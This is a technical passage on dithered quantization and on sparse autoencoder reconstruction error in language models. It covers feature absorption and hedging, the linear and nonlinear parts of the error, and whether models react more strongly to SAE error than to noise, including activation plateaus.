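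A wider range avoids clipping but makes the steps coarser. *Limits of Applicability of the Theory* gives rules of thumb for the range that minimizes the total error of plain rounding. For a Gaussian signal and b bits, the range should extend to about (1.39 + 0.32b)σ on each side, or 2.7σ at four bits and 4σ at eight. For a Laplacian signal, which has heavier tails, the limits are 3.7σ at four bits and 7σ at eight. These ranges all clip a few values, so a designer who uses them gives up exact independence for a smaller total error.

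The decoder needs the dither v in order to subtract it. Sending v with each number would defeat the purpose of compression, so in practice both sides generate it from a shared seed with a pseudorandom generator. Gray points out that the theorem does not strictly cover pseudorandom numbers, because they are not random. The decoder must also stay synchronized with the encoder. As Kasher and colleagues note, the reconstruction Q(x + v) − v no longer lies on the quantizer's levels, so the system must represent it at high resolution. Hardware that saves time by computing directly on four-bit numbers loses that advantage once it subtracts the dither.

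Simpler substitutes for uniform dither do not always make the error independent of the signal. Ghosh and Pamarti (2012), in *Dithered quantizers with negligible in-band dither power*, built dither by filtering a stream of random bits so that most of its power fell outside the frequencies of interest. They tested two filters on a sine wave and a five-level quantizer. One filter met their mathematical conditions and gave an almost white error. The other added less noise but violated the conditions, and the error again contained tones at multiples of the input frequency.

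Sometimes the signal needs no dither because it already contains enough noise. Rapp, Dawson and Goyal (2018), in *Estimation from Quantized Gaussian Measurements*, consider repeated measurements of a fixed quantity with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. If σ is much smaller than the step Δ, plain rounding usually returns the same level every time, and a thousand measurements are no better than one. Subtractive dither then helps a great deal, but Rapp and colleagues find that it no longer helps once σ exceeds roughly a third of the step. By then the noise itself keeps the average rounding error small. The sawtooth series bounds that error at 0.036Δ for σ = Δ/3 and 0.0023Δ for σ = Δ/2, wherever the fixed quantity lies within its cell.

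Finally, all these results are averages over fresh draws of the dither. If an engineer draws v once and keeps it, the quantizer is deterministic again, with its levels shifted by a fixed amount. For a Gaussian signal and a frozen v, the covariance of the subtractively dithered error is

Cov(e, x) = 2σ² Σ (−1)^(k+1) cos(2πkv/Δ) exp(−2π²k²σ²/Δ²).

With the step Δ = 2.67σ from the outlier example, the covariance between signal and error is 0.12σ² when the offset v is 0, nearly zero when v is Δ/4, and −0.12σ² when v is Δ/2. It averages to zero over all v, but a system that uses only one v gets the covariance for that v.

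The same limit applies when an engineer rounds a network's weights stochastically and stores the result. Each weight's error has mean zero over the random draws, so the errors partly cancel in a sum over thousands of weights. But the stored errors are the same for every input, so they don't average out over many inputs, as they would if the engineer rounded the original weights afresh for each one.

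## What sparse autoencoders leave out of an activation

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) uses no dither, so its error e is a function of the activation x. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark model an activation as a sum of features, each a direction with its own strength, plus a dense component that no small set of directions can represent. Only a few features are active on any one input. The SAE's dictionary, its set of decoder directions, covers some of the features. Under this model, the error has three parts: the active features missing from the dictionary, the dense component, and the mistakes the SAE makes on features it does represent.

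### Where the error comes from

The simplest of these mistakes is shrinkage from the L1 penalty. If a feature's direction has length 1 and is perpendicular to all the others, a penalty of weight λ lowers its coefficient by λ/2. The error therefore contains λ/2 times the direction of every active latent, along with the whole of any feature whose coefficient is below λ/2.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether this shrinkage was the only harm caused by the L1 penalty. They froze the directions of an L1-trained SAE on a one-layer language model and learned new scales and offsets for its coefficients. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap to their Gated design, which suggests that the penalty had also made the SAE learn worse directions.

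TopK and JumpReLU SAEs avoid the L1 penalty, but they discard some coefficients. A JumpReLU latent with a threshold of 1 keeps a coefficient of 1.01 unchanged but sets one of 0.99 to zero, which leaves that latent's whole contribution in the error. A TopK SAE with k = 64 drops the 65th largest coefficient however large it is, so its error tends to be bigger on activations with many active features.

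Features missing from the dictionary are mostly the rare ones, because SAEs are trained to reduce squared error, which favors the features that contribute most variance. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built synthetic activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. About 20 features were active at a time, and their frequencies ranged from one input in 16 to one in 300,000. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and the correct average number of active ones. All four designs explained about 71 percent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, almost all of them among the most frequent. TopK did best, with 43 percent. At these frequencies, the most common 9 percent of features supply nearly 60 percent of the variance, so an SAE can miss most of the features and still reconstruct activations fairly well.

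A dense component is also hard to capture because random noise in a space of several thousand dimensions needs thousands of coefficients, and an SAE that activates 60 latents has only 60. OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* found that SAE error falls with width as a power law plus a constant, and suggested that unstructured activity might explain the constant. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the exponents behind that suggestion as about −0.26 for activations of GPT-2 small and −0.04 for Gaussian noise of the same dimension. Doubling the number of latents thus shrinks the width-dependent part of the error by about 16 percent for the activations and 3 percent for the noise. As Shi and colleagues point out, the constant is extrapolated beyond the widths that anyone measured, so it does not prove that some error is irreducible.

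Some features also have more than one dimension. GPT-2 small, for example, arranges the days of the week in a circle. If an SAE covers a circle with eight evenly spaced latents and activates only the nearest one, it loses 5 percent of the circle's variance. With 16 latents, it loses 1.3 percent. As a point moves around the circle, the error rises and falls in a sawtooth, like the rounding error of a uniform quantizer. Activating two latents at once would remove this error, so the error comes from the limit on active latents as much as from the circle.

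### Absorption and hedging

Correlations between features create two further problems, one of which need not show up in the error at all.

In feature absorption, the latent for a general feature is inactive on inputs where a more specific latent is active. Suppose feature 2 ("the word *short*") occurs only together with feature 1 ("starts with S"), and both have strength 1 and perpendicular directions w₁ and w₂. The natural SAE activates two latents when both features are present. Another SAE gives the second latent the decoder direction w₁ + w₂ and subtracts w₂ from the first latent's encoder, so only the second latent is active when both features are present. Both SAEs reconstruct every input perfectly. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that moving gradually from the first SAE to the second steadily lowers the sparsity penalty while the reconstruction stays perfect.

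Error appears when the strengths vary. If feature 1 has strength 0.8 and feature 2 has strength 1.2, the absorbing SAE returns 1.2 of each, so the error is −0.4w₁. The reconstruction contains too much of the general feature whenever the specific one is stronger.

Shi and colleagues describe a case in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. One latent activates on words beginning with S but not on "short", where a latent for that word activates instead. Zeroing the "short" latent lowered the model's score for the correct first letter, relative to the other letters, by more than 6, while no other latent had an effect above 0.5. The evidence from trained models covers only first-letter spelling, so it is unclear how common absorption is elsewhere.

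Hedging, by contrast, comes from the squared error itself. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) study an SAE with too few latents for the features in its data. Their smallest example has one latent and two perpendicular features of strength 1. Feature 1 occurs alone on 30 percent of inputs and together with feature 2 on another 10 percent. The latent should represent only feature 1, but the squared error is smallest when its direction also includes feature 2, at about 0.3 times the weight of feature 1. This lowers the mean squared error from 0.10 to 0.07.

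The remaining error depends systematically on the signal because the SAE roughly estimates feature 2, which occurs only sometimes, from feature 1. When feature 1 occurs alone, the reconstruction still contains 0.28 of feature 2, so the error along feature 2 is −0.28. When both occur, the reconstruction contains only 0.36 of feature 2, so the error is +0.64.

If the two features are negatively correlated, the latent includes a negative component of feature 2. A stronger L1 penalty can prevent hedging when the features are positively correlated, but it has no effect when they are negatively correlated or when feature 2 occurs only with feature 1. If the features are independent, the latent contains none of feature 2, and the decoder's constant offset includes feature 2 in proportion to how often it occurs.

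Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging in language models by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE and continuing training. If an old latent had contained part of a missing feature, it should lose that part when a new latent learns the feature. They measured how far the old decoder directions moved within the space spanned by the new ones, and subtracted the movement within the space spanned by 64 random directions. The difference was positive for every SAE they tested on Gemma 2 2B, at widths from 128 to 65,536 latents, but was much larger for narrow SAEs. In a similar test, they added a single latent, which responded to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of this feature was one for "rel", an HTML attribute used to link style sheets.

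Widening an SAE reduces hedging but makes absorption worse, so no choice of width avoids both.

### How much of the error a linear map can predict

Engels, Smith and Tegmark measured how much of a real SAE's error depends linearly on the activation. They used the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, with SAEs from two public collections, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. They ran 300 texts of 1,024 tokens each through the models and dropped the first 200 tokens of each text, which SAEs reconstruct unusually well. They fitted linear regressions on 150,000 of the remaining activations and tested them on the other 97,000. The results below are R² values, the share of the variance in the test data that a regression explains.

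The first regression predicted the squared length of the error, a single number per token. Its R² was between 70 and 95 percent across widths, sparsity levels, layers and models, and was lowest in the first few and last few layers. Simpler predictors, such as token identity, activation length or the number of active latents, generally did much worse, except that token identity did better in the first few layers.

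The second regression predicted the error vector itself, with one output for each coordinate. R² ranged from 15 to 72 percent and fell as SAEs got wider or activated more latents.

The length of the error can be highly predictable even when most of the error vector is not. Suppose that x determines the length exactly, but the error points forwards or backwards along some line in a pattern that no linear function of x captures. The R² would then be 100 percent for the length and zero for the vector.

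Engels and colleagues suggest why the error's length is so predictable. If the error is a sum of perpendicular features, each off or on at a fixed strength s, then each active feature adds s² to the squared length. A linear function of the activation can compute this sum exactly by giving each feature's direction the weight s. Real features vary in strength and overlap a little, so the prediction is imperfect.

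They then split the error e into a linear error, which is the best linear prediction of e from the activation x, and a nonlinear error, which is the remainder. In the middle layers they studied most closely, wider SAEs with the same average number of active latents had less linear error, but the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as a share of the activation's variance. This also held token by token. In some other layers, the nonlinear error shrank somewhat as width increased.

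Wide SAEs also have high error on the same tokens as narrow ones. For SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, a narrow SAE's squared error on each token, multiplied by a single constant, predicted a wider SAE's squared error on that token well.

### How much predictability squared-error training forces

Some of the error's linear predictability from the activation is unavoidable, because squared-error training makes the two correlate. A short derivation gives the minimum R² to expect.

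Assume that the error is uncorrelated with the reconstruction, as it is when the decoder is the least-squares optimum for the activations in question. Let Var and Cov stand for sums over all coordinates. Then Cov(e, x) = Var(e), as the first section showed. Now predict the error with the crudest possible linear map, which multiplies the activation by one constant c, with both x and e measured from their means. The mean squared difference between the error and this prediction is

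Var(e) − 2c·Var(e) + c²·Var(x).

It is smallest at c = Var(e)/Var(x), which is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). There it equals Var(e)·(1 − FVU), so this one-constant map already explains a share FVU of the error's variance. The best linear map does at least as well, and therefore

R² ≥ FVU.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the same bound. If an SAE leaves 30 percent of the variance unexplained, at least 30 percent of its error is linearly predictable, even if the SAE treats every feature alike. An L1 penalty usually makes Cov(e, x̂) positive, which raises this minimum further.

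The R² in this bound gives more weight to coordinates with more error. Engels and colleagues instead average R² equally over the coordinates. Shi and colleagues caution that this averaged R² is not the share of the error's total variance that the regression explains. A similar bound holds for the averaged R² if the error in each coordinate is uncorrelated with the reconstruction in that coordinate. The argument then applies to each coordinate separately, and the floor is the plain average of the coordinates' FVUs. This floor can differ from the overall FVU when a few coordinates account for much of the variance.

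How far do the measurements exceed the floor? For SAEs with about 60 active latents on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Shi and colleagues report the fitted curve

FVU = 0.186 + 2.708·(number of latents)^(−0.317).

The resulting FVU is 0.31 at 16,384 latents and 0.22 at about a million. Engels and colleagues say that the linear and nonlinear errors of the 16,384-latent SAE are roughly equal in size, so R² is about 0.5. Squared-error training alone accounts for about 0.3 of that 0.5. This minimum falls as SAEs improve, so at least part of the decline in R² for wider SAEs was to be expected.

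The amount by which R² exceeds the floor measures how unevenly the SAE loses variance. For example, activations might have two equally large groups of perpendicular directions with the same variance. If the SAE loses 20 percent of the variance in both groups, the FVU and R² are both 0.2. If it loses 40 percent in one group and nothing in the other, the FVU is still 0.2 but R² is 0.4. If it loses a few directions entirely and keeps the rest intact, R² is 1. An R² of 0.5 with a floor of 0.3 therefore supports Engels and colleagues' interpretation that SAEs mostly fail to learn certain subspaces, though less strongly than it would with a floor of zero.

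If the regression only undid a uniform shrinkage, its prediction would point in the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity of 1. The paper reports a cosine similarity of about 0.5, which also suggests that the regression does more than undo shrinkage.

The floor does not explain the constant nonlinear error either. If R² were exactly at the floor, the nonlinear part would be FVU·(1 − FVU), which falls from 0.21 to 0.17 between the two widths above. The measured nonlinear part changed less than that.

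Comparing the lengths of reconstructions and activations gives a rough test of the assumption. If it holds, a reconstruction should be about √(1 − FVU) times as long as its activation, or 0.89 times for an FVU of 0.2. Engels and colleagues found that Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10 percent shorter than the activations, close to this prediction. The fitted curve implies somewhat smaller ratios, from 0.83 to 0.88, but it leaves out the activations' mean. The SAE can reproduce the mean through its constant offset, which brings the two lengths closer together. Minimizing squared error would shorten reconstructions by about this much, so the shortening is not evidence that these SAEs suffer from L1-style shrinkage.

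### What the linear and nonlinear errors contain

If the linear error consists mostly of features that the SAE has not learned, a new SAE should be able to learn them. Engels and colleagues tested this with the 16,384-latent SAE, training one new SAE on its linear error and another on its nonlinear error, each on about 100 million tokens. The first left an FVU of about 0.54 and the second about 0.59. They also had Llama 3.1 70B write descriptions of 1,000 latents from each SAE and use them to predict when the latents would be active. The predictions were about 5 percentage points better for the SAE trained on the linear error.

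Both differences are in the expected direction but small. Both SAEs left more than half of their input unexplained, so even the linear error does not break down easily into sparse features. The length of the nonlinear error was also harder to predict from the activation.

For their size, the two parts of the error affect the model's predictions about equally. Replacing an activation with its reconstruction raises the model's cross-entropy loss on next-token prediction. Engels and colleagues added either the linear or the nonlinear error back to the reconstruction and measured how much of the lost performance returned. Each part restored a share roughly proportional to its size, though the linear error may have restored slightly more. An explanation that ignores the nonlinear error therefore leaves out computation that the model uses.

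Engels and colleagues suspect that the nonlinear error consists largely of the SAE's mistakes on features it does represent, while the linear error contains the missing features and the dense component. To test whether the regression can separate these sources, they used SAE reconstructions, which are sums of known directions, as artificial activations and passed them through the SAE again. They added noise to the artificial activations to simulate the dense component, and to the SAE's output to simulate its mistakes. The regression's estimates of the two amounts of noise had correlations of 0.98 and 0.90 with the actual amounts. The method did not work as expected when the artificial activations were sums of random directions, so its success may depend on how feature directions are arranged in a real model.

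*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained SAEs for Gemma 2 9B on clinical text only and compared them with the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs. The specialized SAEs left a smaller error, and a smaller fraction of it was linearly predictable. This is consistent with much of the linear error being missing features, because an SAE that covers a narrower domain has room for more of that domain's features. But the lower floor that comes with a smaller error would also reduce R², so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of missing features.

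### Whether a smaller error means better features

Recent work shows that the SAE with the smaller reconstruction error at a given L0, the average number of active latents, is not always the better one. SAE designers commonly treat it as better when they compare their methods by plotting error against L0.

Reconstruction alone cannot identify features. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) argues this for a linear autoencoder with k perpendicular decoder directions of length 1. Rotating these directions among themselves, and the encoder with them, leaves every reconstruction unchanged but changes what each latent stands for. Sparsity, which is meant to rule out such alternatives, does not always do so. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) considers activations that all lie along one direction v. An SAE can reconstruct them with two latents that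 point mostly along u and −u, where u is perpendicular to v, and that each have a small component along v. When the two latents activate equally, their u components cancel and their v components add up to the exact activation. Another SAE can do the same with a different perpendicular direction, so infinitely many TopK SAEs have zero error, and some pairs of them have almost no direction in common.

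A worse problem arises when L0 is too low. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built activations from 50 known features in 100 dimensions, with 11 active on average. An SAE trained with an L0 of 11 recovered the features exactly. An SAE trained with an L0 of 5 mixed correlated features together, yet its mean squared error was 2.73, lower than the 4.88 of an SAE with the correct directions and the same L0. They prove that when L0 is below the true number of active features, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the expected squared error, so training that starts from it moves away.

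This is also hedging, but it is caused by too few active latents rather than too few latents overall. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that the mixing increased sharply when L0 fell below about 200. The latents were also most useful for detecting known concepts at an L0 of about 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. If a similar threshold applies to the 9-billion-parameter model, the SAEs that Engels and colleagues studied, which had an L0 of about 60, probably hedge too.

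SAEs also recover fewer features when too many latents are active. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) trained SAEs on a toy model that represents 22 features in 8 dimensions. Weakening the L1 penalty raised L0 from 8 to 15 and lowered the reconstruction loss from 0.0052 to 0.0031, but the share of features recovered fell from 27 to 15 percent. A TopK SAE with an L0 of about 4 recovered all 22. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026), another synthetic study, the SAEs reconstructed their inputs almost perfectly but activated about ten times too many latents. Across the study's settings, they matched on average no more than 3.6 percent of the 256 true features.

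To test how much the learned directions matter in a real model, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with either the decoder or the encoder directions fixed at random values, or with decoder directions that could move only slightly from random starting points. The best of these restricted SAEs explained 79 percent of the variance, compared with 85 percent for fully trained ones. Automatic interpretability ratings of the latents were 0.87 against 0.90, and scores for detecting known concepts with a single latent were 0.69 against 0.72. An SAE can evidently do well on the usual tests even when it has barely learned its directions.

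The learned directions still have some value. The restricted SAEs still learned thresholds, offsets and whichever weights were free to change. Shi and colleagues also cite a stricter test, in which researchers edited a few latents to control how GPT-2 small decides which of two people a sentence refers to. An SAE with random decoder directions did markedly worse than trained ones. In a transformer trained on chess games, where the true state of the board is known, the best SAEs' latents reconstructed the board with a score of 0.85. SAEs trained on a transformer with random weights scored 0.01, and simple linear classifiers trained on the board positions scored 0.98.

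*Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders* shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations perfectly and have the correct dictionary of feature directions, yet still get the features' coefficients (their strengths) wrong. This can happen because different sets of coefficients can add up to the same activation when directions overlap. The paper proposes an extra training term that rewards consistent coefficients, which improved recovery on synthetic and real data.

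All the recovery rates above come from activations whose features the researchers chose. Nobody has a list of the features in a language model, and the model may itself merge features that usually occur together. Shi and colleagues note that an SAE that reproduced this merging would fail a recovery test even though it described the model correctly.

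## Whether models react more strongly to reconstruction error than to random noise

Replacing a language model's activation x with an SAE's reconstruction x̂ makes the model's predictions worse. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites a case in which performance fell to roughly that of a model trained with 10 percent of the pretraining compute. Any change to an activation disturbs the layers after it, so the useful comparison is with random noise of the same length. If SAE error does more harm than such noise, it may be because the error depends on x in a harmful way, or merely because it points in directions the model is sensitive to. In the latter case, noise that is independent of x but points in similar directions would do equal harm.

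### What to expect from a small error

Replacing x with x̂ = x − e changes the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next tokens. The KL divergence between the original and the new probabilities is zero when e is zero and can never be negative, so it starts out flat in every direction. For small errors it is approximately quadratic:

KL ≈ ½ eᵀF(x)e.

The matrix F(x), the Fisher information, describes how sensitive the probabilities are to movement in each direction from x. Averaging over inputs gives two sums:

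E[KL] ≈ ½ Σᵢⱼ E[Fᵢⱼ(x)]·E[eᵢeⱼ] + ½ Σᵢⱼ Cov(Fᵢⱼ(x), eᵢeⱼ).

If the error has mean zero, the left-hand sum depends only on the error's covariance matrix and the model's average sensitivity. Suppose a model is equally sensitive to a tenth of the dimensions and insensitive to the rest. Isotropic noise, which favors no direction, has a tenth of its squared length in the sensitive dimensions. An error of the same length with three tenths of its squared length there causes three times the KL divergence, even if it is independent of x.

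The right-hand sum is zero for independent error and positive when the error tends to point in the directions the model is sensitive to on the current input. For example, a model might be sensitive to direction A on half of its inputs and to direction B on the other half. An error that always lies along the sensitive direction causes twice the KL divergence of one that lies along A or B at random, although both can have the same covariance matrix.

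Neither sum contains the covariance between e and x. Flipping the sign of the error on randomly chosen inputs would remove all its correlation with x without changing any product eᵢeⱼ, so the average KL divergence would stay the same. Signal correlation in the strict sense therefore cannot make a small error more harmful by this measure, although other kinds of dependence on x can.

Reconstruction error affects logit differences differently from KL divergence. Logits are the scores that a model turns into probabilities, and researchers often track the difference between the logits of two candidate tokens. The error e changes this difference by about −g(x)·e, where g(x) is the difference's gradient with respect to the activation. This change averages to zero if the error has mean zero and is independent of the activation, but it may not if the two are correlated. Even if g is the same for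 every input, the changes from correlated error cancel only across all inputs, not across those where the relevant feature is strong. If an SAE keeps 80 percent of the variance along g, the error lowers the logit difference by an average of 0.4 on inputs where the activation raises it by 2 above its mean. Halving the error halves this reduction but divides the KL divergence by four.

### Several times worse than isotropic noise

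In March 2024, the interpretability researcher Wes Gurnee compared SAE error with isotropic noise in GPT-2 small, using 16,000 sequences of 128 tokens. He replaced the activations at one layer with their SAE reconstructions and measured the KL divergence between the model's original and altered predictions. He then repeated the test, replacing each activation with a random point as far from the original as the reconstruction was. For SAEs trained on the residual stream, the reconstructions caused 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence as the random points, depending on the layer. For SAEs trained on the outputs of attention heads, the ratio was 0.9 to 1.7. Gurnee expected a smaller effect there because one layer's output is a small part of the residual stream.

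SAE reconstructions shifted the whole distribution of KL values upward, so the large ratios did not come from a few extreme tokens. But the gap varied widely between tokens. For single tokens, Gurnee compared the SAE reconstruction with 500 random points at the same distance from the original activation. Many reconstructions increased KL about as much as a typical random point, while many others increased it far more.

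Gurnee drew the noise for each token separately, but SAE errors on neighboring tokens might resemble each other and add up. To test whether this explained the SAE errors' larger effect, he replaced only the 32nd token's activation and followed the predictions over the next 16 tokens. The SAE reconstruction still caused more than twice as much KL divergence as noise at that token and, except in the last layer, at the next one. The gap also remained after a correction for the reconstructions' smaller norm. This rules out uniform shrinkage as the main cause, but not the uneven shrinkage that squared-error training produces.

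The result also holds beyond GPT-2 and SAEs with an L1 penalty. *Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2025) repeated the test on the middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B with a TopK SAE and found a ratio of 2.99. Adding a second network, which predicted the SAE's error from its active latents, lowered the ratio to 2.1 and cut the reconstruction error by 23 percent. If Claflin kept the noise at its original length, the smaller error alone would explain most of the drop in the ratio.

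### Noise that resembles real activations

Isotropic noise is a weak comparison because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, a property called anisotropy. A model is unlikely to be sensitive to directions in which its activations hardly vary. Lee and Heimersheim (2024) therefore reran Gurnee's experiment with two other kinds of noise in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*. One was the difference between two random vectors drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations. The other was the difference between the model's activations on two unrelated inputs. They scaled each difference to the length of the SAE's error.

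Lee and Heimersheim confirmed that SAE reconstructions did far more harm than isotropic noise. But both new kinds of noise generally produced a KL divergence close to the SAE's, although the match varied considerably between layers. At layer 6, SAEs with different numbers of active latents all had nearly the same KL divergence as the covariance-matched noise. When the error at that layer was stretched or shortened, its KL divergence still followed a curve close to that of the matched noise.

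The new noise is independent of the activation it disturbs but still reproduces most of the SAE's effect, which suggests that direction is the main cause of Gurnee's gap. The two kinds of noise also have similar effects, which supports this explanation. Gaussian vectors and real activations have very different distributions but the same covariance, and for small independent errors the formula requires only the covariance.

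This inference has a weakness, however, because Lee and Heimersheim matched the noise to the covariance of the activations, not to that of the SAE's errors. An SAE reconstructs high-variance directions best, so its error is probably spread more evenly than the activations are. Suppose the directions to which the model is sensitive contain 90 percent of the activations' variance but only 45 percent of the SAE's squared error. The noise and the error would still cause equal KL divergence if the model were twice as sensitive on the inputs where the error fell in those directions. Half of the error's harm would then come from its dependence on the signal, and the comparison would not reveal it.

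Researchers could settle the question by perturbing each activation with the SAE's error from an unrelated token, scaled to the right length. This noise would have nearly the same covariance as the activation's own error but no connection to the activation, so any remaining gap in the model's reaction would measure dependence on the signal. Lee and Heimersheim's comparisons do not include this test.

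*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* splits reconstruction error into a linear part, which carries all of the correlation with x, and a nonlinear part, which is uncorrelated with x. Both raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to their size. If correlation were the main cause of the harm, the linear error should have raised the loss far more for its size. The result is evidence against correlation as the main cause, but not against every kind of dependence, because the nonlinear error is still a function of x.

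Engels and colleagues write that Gurnee's effect disappears with a better baseline. Lee and Heimersheim's conclusion is weaker, since they leave the differences between layers unexplained.

### Errors that remove part of the signal

Lee and Heimersheim also found a case in which alignment with the signal matters. An earlier experiment moved each activation x toward another activation x′, in the direction x′ − x, which contains the negative of the original activation. These perturbations changed the model's output more than perturbations of the same length along the difference between two unrelated activations.

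Lee and Heimersheim regard directions of the form x′ − x as an unfair comparison for SAE errors, which need not involve the original activation x. However, squared-error training makes SAE errors involve x to some extent. A multiple of x accounts for a share of the error's variance equal to the FVU, so the share is a fifth when the FVU is 0.2. For x′ − x, with x and x′ independent, the share is half. An SAE's error therefore falls between Lee and Heimersheim's two types of perturbation, and is closer to the one that does not involve x.

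Part of the extra harm may be geometric. If x and x′ are perpendicular and equally long, moving all the way from x to x′ removes x entirely and turns the activation by 90 degrees. Adding a vector perpendicular to x and as long as that move keeps x intact and turns the activation by only 55 degrees. For perturbations shorter than about 0.41 times the activation's length, moving toward x′ turns the activation less than adding a perpendicular vector does.

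Changing an activation's direction matters because transformers normalize activations before each layer processes them. In the Pythia family of language models, *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) found that changing an activation's direction raised the loss up to 42.9 times as much as changing its length by the same displacement, though other architectures behaved differently. The component of an SAE's error that lies exactly along x only shortens the activation, so it is probably among the least harmful.

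This allows a rough estimate of how much harm signal correlation adds through shrinkage alone. Suppose activations have mean zero and an SAE has an FVU of 0.2, with its error perpendicular to the reconstruction. The angle between the reconstruction and the activation is then about 27 degrees. Noise of the same length, perpendicular to the activation, turns the activation by about 24 degrees. If harm grows with the square of the angle, the SAE's error does about 20 percent more harm than the noise, well below the 120 to 350 percent more that Gurnee measured.

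Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, found that setting an SAE latent to zero affected a model's performance much more than doubling it, as Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) recount in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*. The two changes have the same length and opposite directions, so the quadratic approximation predicts the same KL divergence for both. The large difference means that removing a whole feature is too big a change for the approximation to hold. An SAE that lacks a feature removes it in this way whenever the feature is active. For such errors, unlike small ones, the sign of the correlation with x can matter.

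### Activation plateaus

The formula also fails because a model's sensitivity changes with distance from x. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) perturbed the last token's activation in ten-token texts, near the start of GPT-2 small. When they turned a real activation toward a random one, the predictions barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees, then changed rapidly. This flat region around a real activation is called an activation plateau. The predictions changed from the start when they instead began with a random vector that had the same mean and covariance as real activations.

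Some of this flatness comes from KL divergence itself. The quadratic formula predicts a flat start, and Giglemiani and colleagues obtained a step-shaped KL curve even when they moved activations in a straight line just before the output, where no later layer could have created a plateau. They therefore recommend measuring the distance between the disturbed and undisturbed activations in a late layer. By that measure, the curve slopes gently before the jump, but real activations still withstand larger disturbances than random vectors do.

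*Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge* (2025) traced the effect through GPT-2 Large by moving gradually between the activations of two texts that differed only in their last token. For some pairs of texts the output changed steadily, but for others it stayed close to one text's output, forming a plateau, and then jumped to the other's. Each layer made the jump sharper. Holding the attention layers' outputs fixed had little effect, but fixing the outputs of the MLP layers, which process each token separately, eliminated the plateaus. A version of the model without normalization had almost the same plateaus.

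These stable regions also appear to be much larger than the regions in which a network computes a single linear function, so the two are not the same (*Characterizing stable regions*, 2024).

One explanation comes from the theory of superposition, in which features' directions overlap, so each active feature slightly disturbs the values of the others. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) show in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* that this interference can grow exponentially over many layers. They prove that if the interference starts small enough, one MLP layer can reduce it by a large factor for up to roughly d^1.5 on-or-off features in d dimensions. Alternating these error-correction layers with computing layers lets a network carry out long computations without losing accuracy.

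Error correction would make a model respond differently to concentrated and scattered disturbances. In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, a random disturbance of length 1 changes the value along any feature direction by about 0.04, while a disturbance of the same length along the feature changes it by 1. If the network treats small values as zero, it removes nearly all of the random disturbance but keeps the one along the feature. SAE error contains whole missing features and dropped coefficients, so its concentration in a few feature directions could make it harmful.

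Hänni and colleagues call the plateaus only weak evidence for this mechanism. Lawrence Chan, one of their co-authors, argued in reply to Heimersheim and Mendel that the plateaus would exist even without superposition. He reasoned that a model that works well must give similar outputs for similar inputs, and that if it reads information along particular directions, most random disturbances will have little effect on what it reads. Heimersheim answered that this explains why a good model should be insensitive but not how it becomes so, which still seems to require some kind of threshold. He has since lost confidence in another result from the same report, that GPT-2 is especially sensitive to directions toward other real activations. Those directions were calculated as x′ − x, the other activation minus the original, and the later work with Lee suggests that the −x term may explain much of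 the sensitivity.

If plateaus protect a model from noise, an SAE reconstruction might do harm by moving the activation off its plateau. Giglemiani and colleagues built artificial activations from SAE latents and found weaker plateaus around them than around real activations, even when the artificial activations imitated the typical frequencies of the latents and the angles between them. But they attribute very little of this difference to SAE reconstruction error. Real activations evidently combine latents in ways that the artificial ones did not reproduce.

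### Evidence from newer models

Experiments in 2026 extended the work on plateaus to newer models, but gave conflicting results on whether models respond more strongly to SAE directions than to random ones. *Finding features in Transformers: Contrastive directions elicit stronger low-level perturbation responses than baselines* (2026) tested Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 1.7B. It compared SAE decoder directions with contrastive directions, each of which is the difference between a model's average activations on two sets of texts that differ in one concept, such as English and Mandarin versions of the same sentences. The models responded at much smaller angles when their activations were turned toward contrastive directions than toward SAE directions. In Qwen, a turn of about 20 degrees toward Mandarin made around 80 percent of the output tokens Mandarin. SAE directions had about as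 little effect as differences between random activations.

An SAE with an FVU of 0.2 rotates activations by up to about 27 degrees. This error would be large enough to change the language of the output if all of it pointed in a single direction that controls the output language, but in practice it spreads over many directions.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, measured whether models better tolerate a disturbance that is spread over several directions. They rotated activations toward one direction, toward another, and toward mixtures of the two, and recorded the angle at which the change in a late layer passed a threshold. They then fitted the exponent p in a formula where the response depends on a weighted sum of the disturbance's components, each raised to the power p. At p = 2, the response is a quadratic form, like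 the KL formula for small errors, and mixing two directions gives no protection after adjusting for the model's sensitivity to each. At higher p, the model tolerates larger disturbances if they are mixtures.

| Direction | Average p in Gemma 2 9B | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
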